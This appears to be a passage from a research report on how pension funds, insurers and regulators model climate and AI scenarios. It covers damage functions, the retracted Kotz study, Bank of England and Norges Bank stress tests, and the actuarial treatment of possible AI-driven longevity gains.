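D = aT² / (1 + aT²)

With a damage coefficient of a = 0.00238, warming of 3°C reduces GDP by 2.1% and warming of 6°C reduces it by 7.9%. Economists have published estimates this low, but Trust and colleagues consider them far out of line with climate science.

As with AI, it matters whether climate change affects the level of output or its growth rate. If a hotter climate lowers output by 5% and growth then resumes at its old pace, the loss stays at 5%. If it takes half a percentage point off growth every year for 75 years, output ends up 31% lower. Trust and colleagues compare two damage functions for the same failed transition to clean energy. The loss by 2100 is 10% with the function that lowers only the level of output, and 63% with the one that also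 slows growth.

An economic model then estimates what the lost output does to profits, interest rates and share prices. If output in 25 years is 15% lower than it would have been, an economy that would have grown 2% a year grows about 1.34% instead. If investors expected the slower growth to last forever, a share with a dividend of 4 and a discount rate of 6% would fall from 100 to 86.

The last step is to revalue the liabilities, which slower growth probably increases. Based on the average estimate from Chow and colleagues' cross-country data, real interest rates would fall by about 0.35 percentage points. The share price would then fall only to 93, but the value of the 22-year example pension would rise from 17.66 to 18.3. A fund that modelled only its investments would miss this increase in its liabilities.

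### The retracted study

In 2024 the NGFS adopted a new damage function from a study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, published in *Nature* that year. The change raised the estimated loss of global output in 2050 from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario, even though the NGFS's assumptions about warming had, if anything, become milder. The older function used only average temperatures. The new one added rainfall and swings in temperature, and allowed a climate shock to hold back output for up to ten years. The NGFS attributes most of the increase in estimated losses to these lingering effects.

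The losses are relative to a hypothetical world without climate change, and output still grows in every scenario. Spread over 25 years, a 15% loss takes about 0.7 percentage points off annual growth, and a 7% loss takes off about 0.3. These reductions are similar in size to many economists' estimates of what AI will add to annual growth.

Other researchers then found that the study's results depended heavily on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. They also argued that the study understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economic conditions and so provide less independent evidence than it assumed. Kotz and colleagues revised their analysis, and the NGFS said in a notice that this had limited effect on the results, but *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

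NGFS (2025) responded the same day by adding a warning to its figures but leaving them in place. It promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new scientific committee would advise on them. The retraction doesn't affect its short-term scenarios, its estimates of damage from storms and floods, or most of its figures for the cost of cutting emissions.

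The American Enterprise Institute's *A huge retraction, the usual playbook and reason for optimism* argues that users should ignore the affected numbers. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* replies that a dispute over the size of the damage does not remove the threat. A fund can accept both points. No published study supports the 7–15% range any more, but the older 2–5% range leaves out rainfall and lasting damage, so returning to it would not be cautious. The fund could still test how a 15% loss would affect it, without treating 15% as an estimate.

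### The Bank of England's exercise

The largest official test of British institutions took place in 2021–22. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes how major banks and insurers estimated their losses over 30 years in three scenarios adapted from those of the NGFS. In the first, governments raise carbon prices steadily. In the second, they start a decade later and raise prices abruptly, which causes a short recession and pushes UK unemployment to 8.5%. In the third, they add no climate policies to those already in place.

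| Scenario | Carbon price in 2050 | Warming by 2050 | Fall in value of insurers' investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Action | Just under $900 | 1.8°C | 8% |
| Late Action | Over $1,000 | 1.8°C | 11% |
| No Additional Action | No rise from about $30 | 3.3°C | 15% |

The Bank made the third scenario deliberately harsh. Scientists would expect 3.3°C of warming only later in the century, but the Bank moved it forward to fit the 30 years. It also chose a path hotter than 90% of those projected. In the scenario, share prices fall by just under 20% in Britain and by 25% in the United States, because investors in 2050 expect worse to come.

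Life insurers' investments lost £200 billion in this scenario, but shareholders bore only about a tenth of the loss. Customers bore much of the rest, because many policies pay out whatever the investments are worth. Annuity insurers also benefited from a rule called the matching adjustment. When corporate bonds fall in price because investors demand a higher yield, the rule lets an insurer that holds such bonds to maturity discount the annuities it owes at a higher rate, so its recorded liabilities fall along with its assets. This makes sense if the companies still repay their bonds in full, but climate change might prevent some of them from doing so.

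Banks' loan losses more than doubled in the Late Action scenario, rising by about £110 billion over 30 years. Climate losses averaged 10–15% of annual profits across banks and insurers. The Bank of England concluded that institutions could bear the cost of a move to net zero without serious damage to their capital.

The estimates were rough. When several institutions assessed the same corporate customer, the highest estimated loss rate was on average about ten times the lowest. Bank staff calculated that in the two worse scenarios, life insurers' investment losses could be around 50% higher than the insurers had reported. But the Bank told institutions to assume their holdings would not change for 30 years, which probably exaggerated the losses. It also left out changes in death rates, which it said could be material for life insurers.

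### Were the results too mild?

Trust and colleagues argue that most scenarios used in finance badly understate the danger of a "hot-house" world, with warming of 3°C or more. They collected published results from major UK investors. One institution expected to lose 0.2% a year if governments cut emissions, whether smoothly or abruptly, and only 0.1% a year in a hot-house world. A loss of 0.1% a year makes a fund 4% smaller after 40 years. Other institutions put the hot-house loss at 1% a year, which would make a fund a third smaller over the same period. The sample is small and anonymous, but every institution warned that its hot-house figures probably understated the physical damage.

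The losses from a hot world look small in these models partly because the models omit some of the damage. The cost of cutting emissions comes early, and the models include it through the carbon price. Much of the damage from warming comes later, and common damage functions leave out rising seas, mass migration and tipping points, at which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet becomes irreversible. The Nordic ESG Lab points out that discounting shrinks the damage that remains. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 in 40 years' time counts as 14 today.

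As one remedy, Trust and colleagues suggest working backwards from ruin. They assume that the economy loses all its output at some level of warming and draw a curve up to that point. If ruin comes at 6°C, warming of 3°C costs about 30% of GDP. If it comes at 4°C, the cost is about 80%. These figures depend on the temperature chosen for ruin, so they aren't estimates of the damage. But the method makes a fund consider what would make it fail, which a scenario with a loss of 0.1% a year does not.

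The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), which provides pensions for UK university staff, instead worked with the University of Exeter and more than 40 experts on four narrative scenarios that run only to 2030, according to the Grantham Research Institute. USS's *Improving climate analysis with the University of Exeter* (2023) explains that the narratives focus on politics, economics, asset prices and extreme weather rather than temperature paths. The University of Exeter says that existing scenarios often understate both the benefits of action and the damage from warming. A horizon of a few years suits an investment manager, but it ends before most of the physical damage would occur and decades before USS's younger members retire.

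The modellers had admitted much of this. In November 2022 the NGFS and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, jointly warned that exercises using the scenarios might understate the risk. The NGFS also says that its scenarios are not forecasts and that institutions remain responsible for managing their own risks. *A tipping point for climate scenarios*, from the consultancy Mercer, asks whether a scenario that understates risk is worthless. Such a scenario can still be useful if it ranks the outcomes correctly. Some of the disclosures get even the ranking wrong, showing the best results in the hottest world.

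### Ortec's larger losses

Some commercial models give much bigger losses. Ortec Finance, which sells scenario models to pension funds, estimated in November 2026 that warming of 2–3°C by 2100 could reduce long-term pension fund returns by about 10–30% relative to current expectations (Professional Pensions, *Climate warming scenarios could hit pension fund returns by up to 30%*, 2026). A year earlier, Ortec applied its scenarios to 180 funds in the six largest pension systems and projected losses of up to 33% by 2050 if the move to clean energy failed (European Pensions, *Failed low-carbon transition could wipe 33% off pension fund returns*).

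A 30% loss of returns can mean two things. If a fund ends up 30% smaller after 40 years than it would have been, it has lost about 0.9 percentage points of return a year, close to the most pessimistic disclosures that Trust and colleagues collected. If the annual return falls by 30%, from 5% to 3.5%, the fund ends up 44% smaller over the same period. Trustees would need to know which was meant before they used the number.

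According to the Nordic ESG Lab, Ortec's results are harsher than those from NGFS scenarios mainly because its damage functions rise steeply with temperature and include some tipping points. This addresses part of the criticism from Trust and colleagues, but the size of the estimated loss still depends on a formula nobody has been able to test at 3°C.

### Did anyone act on the results?

Running climate scenarios has become routine. In a 2022 survey by the Global Association of Risk Professionals, cited by Trust and colleagues, more than 80% of financial firms ran them, up from under half in 2019. Nearly 80% said regulators required them to report climate risks. But no survey seems to have measured how many firms changed an investment because of their scenarios.

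Some people who work with pension trustees are sceptical of scenario analysis. Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser quoted by Trust and colleagues, said few boards had made significant changes to their investments, which made the analysis "an expensive exercise of little practical value". Riddaway (2026), a trustee, similarly complains in *Why pension schemes need to stop reporting on climate* that schemes spend heavily on modelling and disclosure and comparatively little on climate solutions. Both want funds to do more about climate change, and neither counts how many funds have changed their investments.

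The Bank of England's exercise led to better risk management but not to new capital requirements, which the Bank had ruled out. About half of the insurers had included climate scenarios in the internal assessments they use to judge how much capital they need. Banks and insurers also said they would reduce their exposure to carbon-intensive industries. But they mostly followed existing plans and chose broadly the same industries in all three scenarios, so the scenarios probably had little influence on those decisions.

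*Modelling climate risks in our portfolio*, from the UN staff pension fund (UNJSPF), describes how the fund included several climate scenarios in its 2023 asset-liability study, which funds use to decide how to divide their money between shares, bonds and other assets. The pensions magazine IPE reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also uses Ortec's scenarios. These examples show that large investors take the scenarios seriously, but not that they invested differently because of them.

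None of these cases involved a new discount rate or mortality table. One likely reason is that climate scenarios rarely come with probabilities, unlike ordinary economic scenarios (Ortec Finance, 2026). An actuary can't include a scenario in a best estimate without giving it some weight, so a scenario without a probability usually ends up in a separate report.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Any AI scenario also needs a formula, like the damage function, that turns AI capabilities into changes in output, wages and death rates. Climate modelling suggests that most of the error will come from this formula. Raising S from 2.5°C to 4°C increases the loss from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the simple formula from 1.5% to 3.7% of GDP, or about two and a half times, but switching between the two damage functions that Trust and colleagues compared changed the loss sixfold. Karger and colleagues'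 survey suggests the same is true for AI, since economists disagreed mostly about its economic effects. A fund should therefore run each AI scenario with formulas from at least two independent sources, so that it still has one to use if another is retracted.

AI modellers have less to start from than climate modellers. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and roughly agree on how much warming it causes. Nobody has a comparable unit for AI progress, or a physical law that relates computing power to medical discoveries.

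The choice of baseline also causes problems in both fields. Climate losses are measured against a hypothetical world without warming, rather than the one funds invest in. An AI scenario that added its gains to the Congressional Budget Office's projection would count some of them twice, because that projection already includes a small boost from AI.

Ranking scenarios by GDP works reasonably well for climate change, since a poorer world is usually worse for investors, but it could badly mislead a pension fund assessing AI. In Maresca's second model, fast growth comes with a safe real interest rate near zero. If people also lived longer, the fastest-growing economy might produce the largest pension deficit. An AI exercise that copied the Bank of England's design and left out death rates would miss much of that deficit. The better measure of severity is the gap between a fund's assets and its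 liabilities.

AI could also affect the economy much faster than climate change. At a 5% discount rate, a loss of 100 counts as 61 today if it arrives in ten years and 14 if it arrives in 40, so discounting would shrink losses from AI less. The Bank assumed that markets would react to late climate policy only when it happened, which would be unrealistic for AI because a single research result could move prices within days. Short narratives like those of USS suit AI better than climate change because its effects could come sooner, although a fund with young members would still need to extend them by several decades. Funds would also find out sooner which scenarios were wrong, since they can compare a scenario for AI in 2030 with events in a few years but must wait decades to check a forecast of GDP in 2100.

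Shared scenarios can lead institutions to make the same trades at once. The Bank of England warned that if many institutions withdrew from the same carbon-intensive companies simultaneously, energy supplies could suffer before cleaner sources were ready. If a regulator gave every insurer the same AI scenario with longer lives and lower interest rates, they might all try to buy long-dated bonds and longevity reinsurance at the same time, pushing up the price of both.

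If a fund decides beforehand what it would do with the results, its AI scenarios are less likely to become another disclosure exercise. For example, the trustees could agree to ask for quotes on a longevity swap if members living five years longer would leave the scheme more than 10% short. The example pension would meet this condition because its cost rises 17% in that case.

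## What AI scenarios do funds and regulators use today?

The most detailed AI scenarios that funds and supervisors published in 2025 and 2026 model a crash in share prices. Moderate productivity gains from AI usually appear within ordinary economic forecasts. Attempts to quantify how AI could transform growth, work and lifespans each cover only part of that transformation.

### Norway's "AI correction"

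Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, estimates each year how much the fund would lose in several possible disasters. The latest edition of its *Stress testing* report applies four scenarios to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025. In one, the "AI correction", heavy spending on AI doesn't deliver the productivity gains that investors expected.

The managers translate a written scenario into changes in dividend growth, the extra return investors demand for owning shares, expected inflation, real interest rates and the term premium. They then estimate how shares, bonds and property would respond, and compare the resulting prices with current ones. In the AI correction scenario, investors expect lower dividends and demand a bigger reward for risk. Central banks cut short-term interest rates, and long-term rates also fall somewhat.

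| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| Fragmented world (trade barriers and rival blocs) | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather and crop failures | −24% | −10% | −20% |

The AI correction would cost the fund 7,439 billion kroner. Under the 3% spending rule, the government's yearly allowance would drop from about 639 billion kroner to 415 billion. The loss is larger than in any historical crisis the managers simulate. A repeat of the worst of those, the financial crisis of 2008–09, would cut today's holdings by 30%.

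The same scenario was much milder in the previous year's edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, in which shares fell 29% and the whole fund lost 18%. Shares made up about 70% of the fund in both years, so the loss nearly doubled because the managers made the scenario harsher. They explain that the stock market had become more concentrated and that AI spending had grown. That is a reasonable judgement, but such a large change in one year shows that neither number is precise.

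Share prices could fall 53% without an extreme change in what investors believe. In the simple share-price formula, the dividend yield equals the discount rate minus the dividend growth rate. For the S&P 500, that gap is 1.06%, and if it widened permanently by 1.2 percentage points, prices would fall 53%.

The gain on bonds is less certain because Norges Bank Investment Management assumes that central banks would intervene. Bonds lose money in its other three scenarios. If an AI crash coincided with a debt crisis and bonds fell 15%, the fund would lose about 42% instead of 35%. Long-dated interest rates also did not fall during the AI sell-off of November 2026.

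In *The Finance Speech*, Nicolai Tangen (2026), who runs the fund, described a much worse case, in which the AI bubble bursts while a trade war between the United States and China escalates. Using the Great Depression as a guide, he assumed that shares would lose at least 80% of their value. The fund would shrink from more than 22,000 billion kroner to less than 10,000 billion, and the spending rule would allow only about 290 billion kroner a year, half the amount in the 2026 budget. Meanwhile, tax revenue could fall and more people could claim unemployment benefits. Tangen considers a full depression less likely than in 1929 because central banks have better tools, but he warns that markets could take a decade to recover.

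Norges Bank uses its scenario analyses to manage risk and prepare for emergencies, including through internal exercises. The analyses don't change the 3% expected return behind the spending rule, which the government sets.

A pension fund that copied the Norwegian test would have to add its liabilities to the test. Suppose a fund has the same mix of assets as Norway's and holds exactly enough for the example pension, 17.66 times the annual payment. After a 35% loss, it has 11.48 times the payment. If the real interest rate also falls from 2% to 1.5%, the pension costs 18.62 times the payment, and the fund holds only 62% of what it needs.

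### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* contains a similar scenario. Investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, and US shares fall 45% over six quarters. The extra yield on corporate bonds over government bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher corporate borrowing costs account for about half of that fall, and lower share prices for just over a third.

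British pension schemes that had not hedged the currency would lose more than 45% on US shares. If the dollar fell 10% against the pound, they would lose about 50%.

The corporate bond shock could perversely lower the recorded liabilities of US company pension plans by raising their discount rates. If one percentage point of the increase in yields reached high-grade corporate bonds and government yields stayed the same, the recorded value of the example pension would fall from 17.66 to 15.94. The company would still owe its pensioners the same amount and might be less able to pay.

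The Bank of England concluded that UK banks could withstand the scenario, because it was no worse for the economy than earlier tests they had passed. That result offers little reassurance to a pension scheme or an annuity insurer, which would suffer different losses. The Bank also assumed that markets for US and UK government bonds would keep working well, and acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if they didn't. It left out effects on jobs, which it plans to study later.

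The Bank asks financial firms to understand how large, concentrated and connected their exposures are. It also wants them to track new links between asset prices that their stress tests might miss. For example, technology companies and electricity suppliers increasingly depend on the same AI projects, so their shares could fall together. A successful new AI model can also hurt companies in other industries, as happened to software firms early in 2026.

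The July report describes AI progress as faster than many experts had expected. It cites METR's estimate that leading models could succeed half of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. A crash could still happen despite rapid technical progress if customers pay less for AI than investors hoped. But the Bank has put numbers only on this disappointing outcome. It discusses the more successful one without numbers, saying that faster growth would make government debt easier to sustain, while heavy investment in AI could push up real interest rates.

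The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) suggests that AI investment may be contributing to higher real rates around the world. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from highly rated companies. If that borrowing stopped in a crash, rates might fall, which would raise the cost of pensions just as shares lost value.

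Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering AI turmoil as a scenario for its next system-wide exercise, which would examine how a shock spreads between banks, insurers, funds and markets. The Bank had not decided by October. Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development as part of a deep global recession.

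The Bank will also add advanced AI to a 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and interrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test could show whether an insurer can keep paying pensions during an attack, but not how long its customers will live or what its investments will earn.

### What supervisors ask of pension schemes and insurers

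The Pensions Regulator, which supervises UK workplace schemes, addressed trustees directly on 22 October 2026. Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) describes its concern that schemes may depend on AI more than they realise. Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on "hidden" AI risks in pension portfolios* sets out what the regulator expects trustees to do:

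- add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI across all their investments
- run scenarios to see how the portfolio would cope with severe but plausible market conditions
- check whether diversification would still work if assets began to move together in a downturn
- question advisers and investment managers about how market developments could affect the scheme
- take action in proportion to the scheme's circumstances

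The first task matters even for a scheme that has never chosen to invest in AI. The Bank of England estimates that the S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, and AI companies about half of the S&P 500. A fund that tracks the global market therefore has about a quarter of its money in US AI companies. If a scheme keeps half of its assets in such a fund, about an eighth of its total assets are in those companies, not counting AI firms elsewhere or the debt that finances data centres.

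All five of the regulator's expectations concern investments, so a scheme could meet them all without learning anything about an AI-driven jump in longevity. Trustees could add longer lives to their scenarios, but many may not think of it unprompted. In the 2025 Standard Life survey, 88% had yet to decide how health innovations might affect their liabilities.

The consultancy Hymans Robertson takes a somewhat wider view in Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments*, pointing out that scheme members might lose their jobs to AI and that disruption could weaken the sponsoring employer. It recommends trustee training, scenario analysis and regular monitoring, and suggests that schemes planning to transfer their risks discuss AI with insurers. It gives no figures that trustees could use in a scenario.

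That last suggestion is useful because a pension scheme and the insurer taking over its pensions might both depend on AI shares or data-centre debt. Trustees who buy a policy to escape market risk would want to know which assets the insurer plans to hold to back it.

At the EU level, EIOPA (2025) judged in December that share prices looked optimistic about how much AI would raise productivity. It called for continued monitoring and prudent risk management, which is much more general than the UK regulator's list. EIOPA's *Financial Stability Report June 2026* (2026) then examined AI more closely.

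EIOPA puts the median European life insurer's capital at 235% of the legal requirement, so that insurer could lose about 57% of its capital before breaching it, assuming the requirement stayed the same. But the longevity part of the requirement is based on the standard 20% cut in death rates, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of a much larger cut caused by AI.

### Moderate gains and asset managers' forecasts

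Scenarios of moderate productivity growth are less visible because forecasters usually build them into their central projections. A fund that uses the Congressional Budget Office's outlook, for example, already assumes a small productivity boost from AI without running an AI scenario.

Asset managers' outlooks work similarly. Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) predicts US growth of about 3% in 2027, supported partly by AI investment. Vanguard expects an uneven transition from building AI infrastructure to using it widely, and notes that in past technology cycles investment could pause before productivity improved. It forecasts returns with a model that simulates 10,000 outcomes for each type of asset, starting from current market conditions.

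An asset manager that published explicit probabilities for AI outcomes would help a pension fund more than one that only widened its range of simulated returns. Suppose one manager is confident that shares will return about 5% a year, while another sees an even chance of 8% if AI succeeds and 2% if it disappoints. Both have an average forecast of 5%, but the pension fund needs the second manager's forecast. The 8% might come with longer lives and different interest rates, and the fund can't match those to the right returns once someone has averaged the returns.

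Vanguard's *Implications of rising bond yields* (Khang, Aliaga-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) lists demand for capital from the AI boom among the causes of the year's rise in yields, alongside energy prices, inflation, central bank policy and government deficits. This explanation concerns current borrowing, so it is little help in estimating interest rates if AI transforms the economy in the 2040s.

Vanguard also earns fees on the money it manages, so it has an obvious reason to prefer "stay invested" to "sell". Its 2027 outlook recommends that financial advisers keep clients invested while adding cheaper US shares, foreign shares and high-quality bonds, and the same page promotes Vanguard's model portfolios. The advice to diversify is sensible and fits the regulators' concerns, but a fund should compare Vanguard's forecasts with those of organisations that don't sell investments.

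### The combination nobody has tested

A few exercises consider more than a crash, though each leaves out something a pension fund would need. The Equable Institute's case of disappointing AI profits and longer lives comes closest to a full combination of effects, but the institute doesn't calculate how that outcome would affect a plan.

| Exercise | Economic growth | Interest rates | Longer lives |
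|---|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank Investment Management's AI correction | Weaker | Lower | Left out |
| Bank of England's July scenario | Weaker | Higher for companies | Left out |
| WTW's century of medical progress in a decade | Left out | Left out | Seven extra years |
| Wachter and Wachter's investment model | Faster | Slightly higher | Left out |
| Equable Institute's disappointing AI case | Weaker tax base | Left out | Yes, without figures |

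The scenarios in the first two rows weren't designed for pension liabilities. Norway's managers choose damaging events that they consider unlikely but plausible over the short to medium term, and they leave out some catastrophes with a very low probability. The Bank of England was looking for near-term threats to the financial system. If people lived longer, most of the extra pension payments would be decades away, so longer lives don't fit easily into either exercise. A pension fund can't ignore them for that reason, though, because its liabilities could rise as soon as its actuary adopted a new mortality table.

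Even a sovereign fund with no pensioners could lose money if AI succeeded. In the earlier share example, the price fell by 20% when expected growth rose from 2% to 3% and the discount rate rose by two points. If the Norwegian fund's shares fell by as much, and its bonds lost 12% from the same rise in interest rates, the fund would lose about 17%, with bonds adding to the loss. That is nearly as much as in its 2024 scenario of AI failure. Dividends would grow faster, but share prices would need about 23 years to catch up with their old path.

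A crash test can favour a pension fund that is protected against market losses but not against its members living longer. A fund that owns no shares and holds inflation-linked bonds exactly matching the 22 payments of the example pension would easily pass the Norwegian and British scenarios, because the value of its bonds and the cost of its pensions would rise or fall together. If AI then added five years to its members' lives and real rates stayed at 2%, the fund would have 17.66 to meet a cost of 20.71, leaving it 15% short. If rates fell to 1%, the bonds would gain value, but the shortfall would widen to about 17%.

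## Should AI scenarios change the central assumptions?

A fund that tested longer lives, faster growth and different interest rates together would still have to decide what to do with the result. A change in the best estimate raises contributions or reserves at the next valuation, while a stress test may change nothing. Actuaries could take one of three positions:

- put AI scenarios into the best estimate, each with a probability
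- leave the best estimate alone and use the scenarios in stress tests and capital requirements
- leave AI out of both until deaths, growth or returns show an effect

Dave, the longevity actuary, would let the actuary choose between the best estimate and capital, depending on how likely the outcome seems.

### A best estimate as an average

EIOPA's *Calculation of technical provisions* reproduces the EU's legal definition of an insurer's best estimate as the "probability-weighted average of future cash-flows", discounted to today. Leaving a scenario out of that average treats its probability as zero. If an insurer believes there is a 10% chance that AI will add five years to the example pension, the pension's average cost is 17.96 times the annual payment. Omitting that scenario would give 17.66, which is 1.7% below the insurer's own best estimate.

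Some actuaries use "best estimate" to mean the single most likely outcome, so they can consistently leave out a 10% chance of transformative AI. Under the FRC's *TAS 100* (2023), the UK standard for actuarial work, actuaries should define the term for their clients. If they did, some of the disagreement about AI would probably disappear.

EU law also explicitly requires insurers to take account of expected medical and technological developments that would materially affect what they pay, under the article reproduced in EIOPA's *Expected future developments in the external environment*. *Expected Future Developments in the External Environment*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), contains the same rule for insurers in Britain. The word "expected" is awkward here because few actuaries think it likely that AI will add ten years to people's lives, but even a small chance of it raises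 the probability-weighted average lifespan.

In guidance written mainly for property and liability insurers, the PRA warns that projecting from past records alone is unlikely to give a true average, because some possible events have never appeared in them. The PRA prefers the term "events not in data" to "extreme events", since an event missing from the records isn't necessarily rare. Insurers must allow for such events and justify any percentage they add to do so. They also can't defend an assumption in their internal models solely by calling it industry standard. By that reasoning, an annuity insurer could not leave AI out of its assumptions just because its competitors do.

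The IFRS Foundation's accounting standard for insurers comes closest to describing how an AI scenario could enter the accounts. Insurers weight each possible trend in death rates by its probability, and include future events that might affect their payments. In one example, at the end of its financial year, an insurer estimates a 20% chance that a major storm will strike. It weights the storm at 20% in that year's accounts, even if the storm strikes before they are published.

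Revised EU rules published in October 2025 also require insurers to avoid over-reliance on past data, but so far only for climate risks. The Actuarial Association of Europe argues in its *AAE Note on the Review of the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2025) that the requirement should apply to every material risk.

### Probabilities without a record

A storm insurer can base its 20% figure on decades of weather records, but nobody has comparable records for AI. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Selection of Assumptions for Measuring Pension Obligations* (2023), the US standard for pension actuaries, allows actuaries to rely on outside experts but says they should consider whether those experts disagree significantly. They plainly disagree about AI, with published suggestions for how much it could lengthen lives ranging from a couple of years to 75. Under the standard, several different assumptions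 can also be reasonable. One actuary might put the chance of five extra years of life at 2% and another at 20%. That difference would change the pension's cost by 3%, and neither actuary could prove the other wrong.

Auditors would also ask why a probability had changed. If conditions are the same as last year, the IFRS Foundation's standard requires an insurer to assess whether its new probabilities are justified. A successful trial of a drug that slows ageing would be a good reason to raise the probability of longer lives, and a better one than an impressive new AI model, which gives little evidence of how soon patients will benefit.

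Stress tests avoid this difficulty because a fund can work out what five extra years would cost without deciding how likely they are. The US standard also allows deliberately pessimistic assumptions when the purpose is to assess risk.

However, accounting for AI only in the capital requirement can leave an insurer with nothing set aside for some risks. Suppose a longevity breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving in the next 30 years and is equally likely each year until it does. Its chance in any one year is then about 0.35%, or 1 in 285, which is too rare to count in Solvency II's 1-in-200 test. If the insurer also leaves the breakthrough out of its best estimate, it sets nothing aside for it.

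Capital tests also depend on historical data. The Actuarial Association of Europe points out that interest rates rose more in 2022 than Solvency II's standard formula had assumed, because the formula's assumption was based on a period of low rates. It also warns that the planned reduction in the risk margin could weaken insurers' resilience, especially for long-term business. Pension schemes generally hold no capital against their stress tests, so a scheme that includes a ten-year gain in longevity only in its stress test has set aside no money for it.

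### Waiting for data

US law largely imposes this position on company pension plans. The IRS's *Mortality Tables for Determining Present Value* (2023) sets the death rates that most of these plans must use to calculate their minimum contributions. Under a limit Congress set in 2022, the projected death rate at any age can't fall by more than 0.78% a year after the valuation date. At that pace, death rates would fall 27% over 40 years, compared with 45% at the 1.5% rate common in UK schemes. Under the IRS's *Plan-Specific Substitute Mortality Tables for Determining Present Value* (2024), a plan can apply to use its own table instead, but must base it on two to five years of its own mortality experience.

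The Treasury must revise the limit if the Social Security Administration's projections change materially, so AI could affect these plans' funding through a government forecast. The same tables, with some modifications, help set the minimum lump sum for members who exchange a pension for cash. If AI lengthened lives faster than the tables allow for before the limit was revised, that minimum would be too low to replace the pension, and some members could lose out.

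Waiting for data makes it harder for sponsors to manipulate the assumption, because it comes from death records, and avoids charging anyone for breakthroughs that never happen. The Actuarial Standards Board requires actuaries to use relevant data only as far as it is reasonably available, but also tells them to consider whether changed conditions have made old data unsuitable. It also says that uncertainty about future mortality improvement does not by itself make zero a reasonable assumption. This doesn't settle whether to add an allowance for AI, because a plan that already assumes 1% a year has allowed for some medical progress. But it weakens the claim that zero is the neutral choice when evidence is limited.

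### What trustees and actuaries would have to justify

British regulations require trustees to choose their funding assumptions prudently, and to consider expected changes in the scheme's risks when they choose mortality tables. Prudence lets them assume longer lives than the unbiased best estimate an employer uses in its accounts. Trustees could therefore defend a modest allowance for AI in a funding valuation more easily than an employer could in its accounts.

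In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act requires the people who run most private plans to act with the care and skill of a prudent person familiar with such matters. Courts look mainly at how they reached a decision with the information they had, rather than at the result. A board that examined the evidence on AI and left AI out of its assumptions would be in a stronger position than one that never discussed it. State and local plans fall under state law, which often sets a similar standard.

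A court may reject an assumption even if it is cautious. In *United Mine Workers of America 1974 Pension Plan v. Energy West Mining* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected the discount rate that a miners' plan had used to bill a departing employer, because the actuary had chosen a risk-free rate rather than one that reflected the returns the plan expected on its own investments. A court might object in the same way to an assumption taken from a general theory about AI, with no link to the plan's own members or assets.

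The FRC gives UK actuaries a workable procedure. If they lack the information to set an assumption reliably, they should consider the range of possible outcomes. They must support important judgements with reasons that an auditor or regulator could assess, and consider credible alternatives. When a decision will stand for some time, they must also identify what would require a review. For example, an actuary who left AI out of the assumptions could commit to reconsidering if regulators approved a drug that slowed ageing.

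### The temptation of a convenient number

Probabilities that nobody can check are especially dangerous when a plan's sponsor benefits from them. Suppose the board of a US public plan with the average assumed return of 6.88% sees a 10% chance of an AI boom that adds five percentage points a year to returns. The board could raise its assumption to 7.38%. With inflation at 2%, the recorded cost of the example pension would fall by about 4%, from 13.4 to 12.8 times the annual payment, and the government sponsoring the plan could immediately contribute less.

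Under the FRC's standard, actuaries are to check for adjustments made "to reflect a desired outcome". The US standard requires an actuary's chosen assumptions to be consistent with one another, so a boom that raised returns should also affect pay and perhaps lifespans. But consistency has a limited effect. If the same 10% scenario also added five years of life, the recorded cost would be 13.0, still 3% lower than before because of an investment boom that had not happened and probably would not.

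A board could raise its expected pension costs to account for AI without raising its expected investment returns. This would bias the result towards caution, so it would not be a best estimate. The US standard permits such a margin, which it calls a provision for adverse deviation, if it suits the purpose of the valuation and the actuary discloses it.

### Do market prices already include AI?

An institution that discounts at market yields should not adjust them for AI. Suppose inflation-linked bonds yield 3% and an actuary adds 0.35 points because AI might raise rates. The recorded value of the example pension falls from 15.94 to 15.39, but bonds that would make the payments still cost 15.94, whether or not bond investors have already allowed for AI. If they have, the actuary has also counted it twice.

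This argument holds even if markets are poor at predicting AI, because a fund pricing a fixed payment doesn't need to forecast AI from yields. How well markets predict AI is disputed. Chow and colleagues cite cases in which prices revealed hidden information. After the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although no official had said that the bombs used lithium. One reader of their original post replied that traders don't assign any probability to transformative AI, so prices can't reveal one. Another pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street does not make bets on interest rates that could last for years. Chow and colleagues also accept that a correct bet would earn nothing if extinction came before prices adjusted.

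Deferring to markets doesn't work for death rates, because no deep market in them exists. The Actuarial Standards Board lets actuaries use annuity prices as market data, but insurers base those prices on their own mortality forecasts, many of which come from the same model. A pension fund that relied on annuity prices would be deferring to other actuaries who also lack data on AI. A fund could add its own allowance for AI without double counting, unless it took its death rates from an insurer's quote that already included one.

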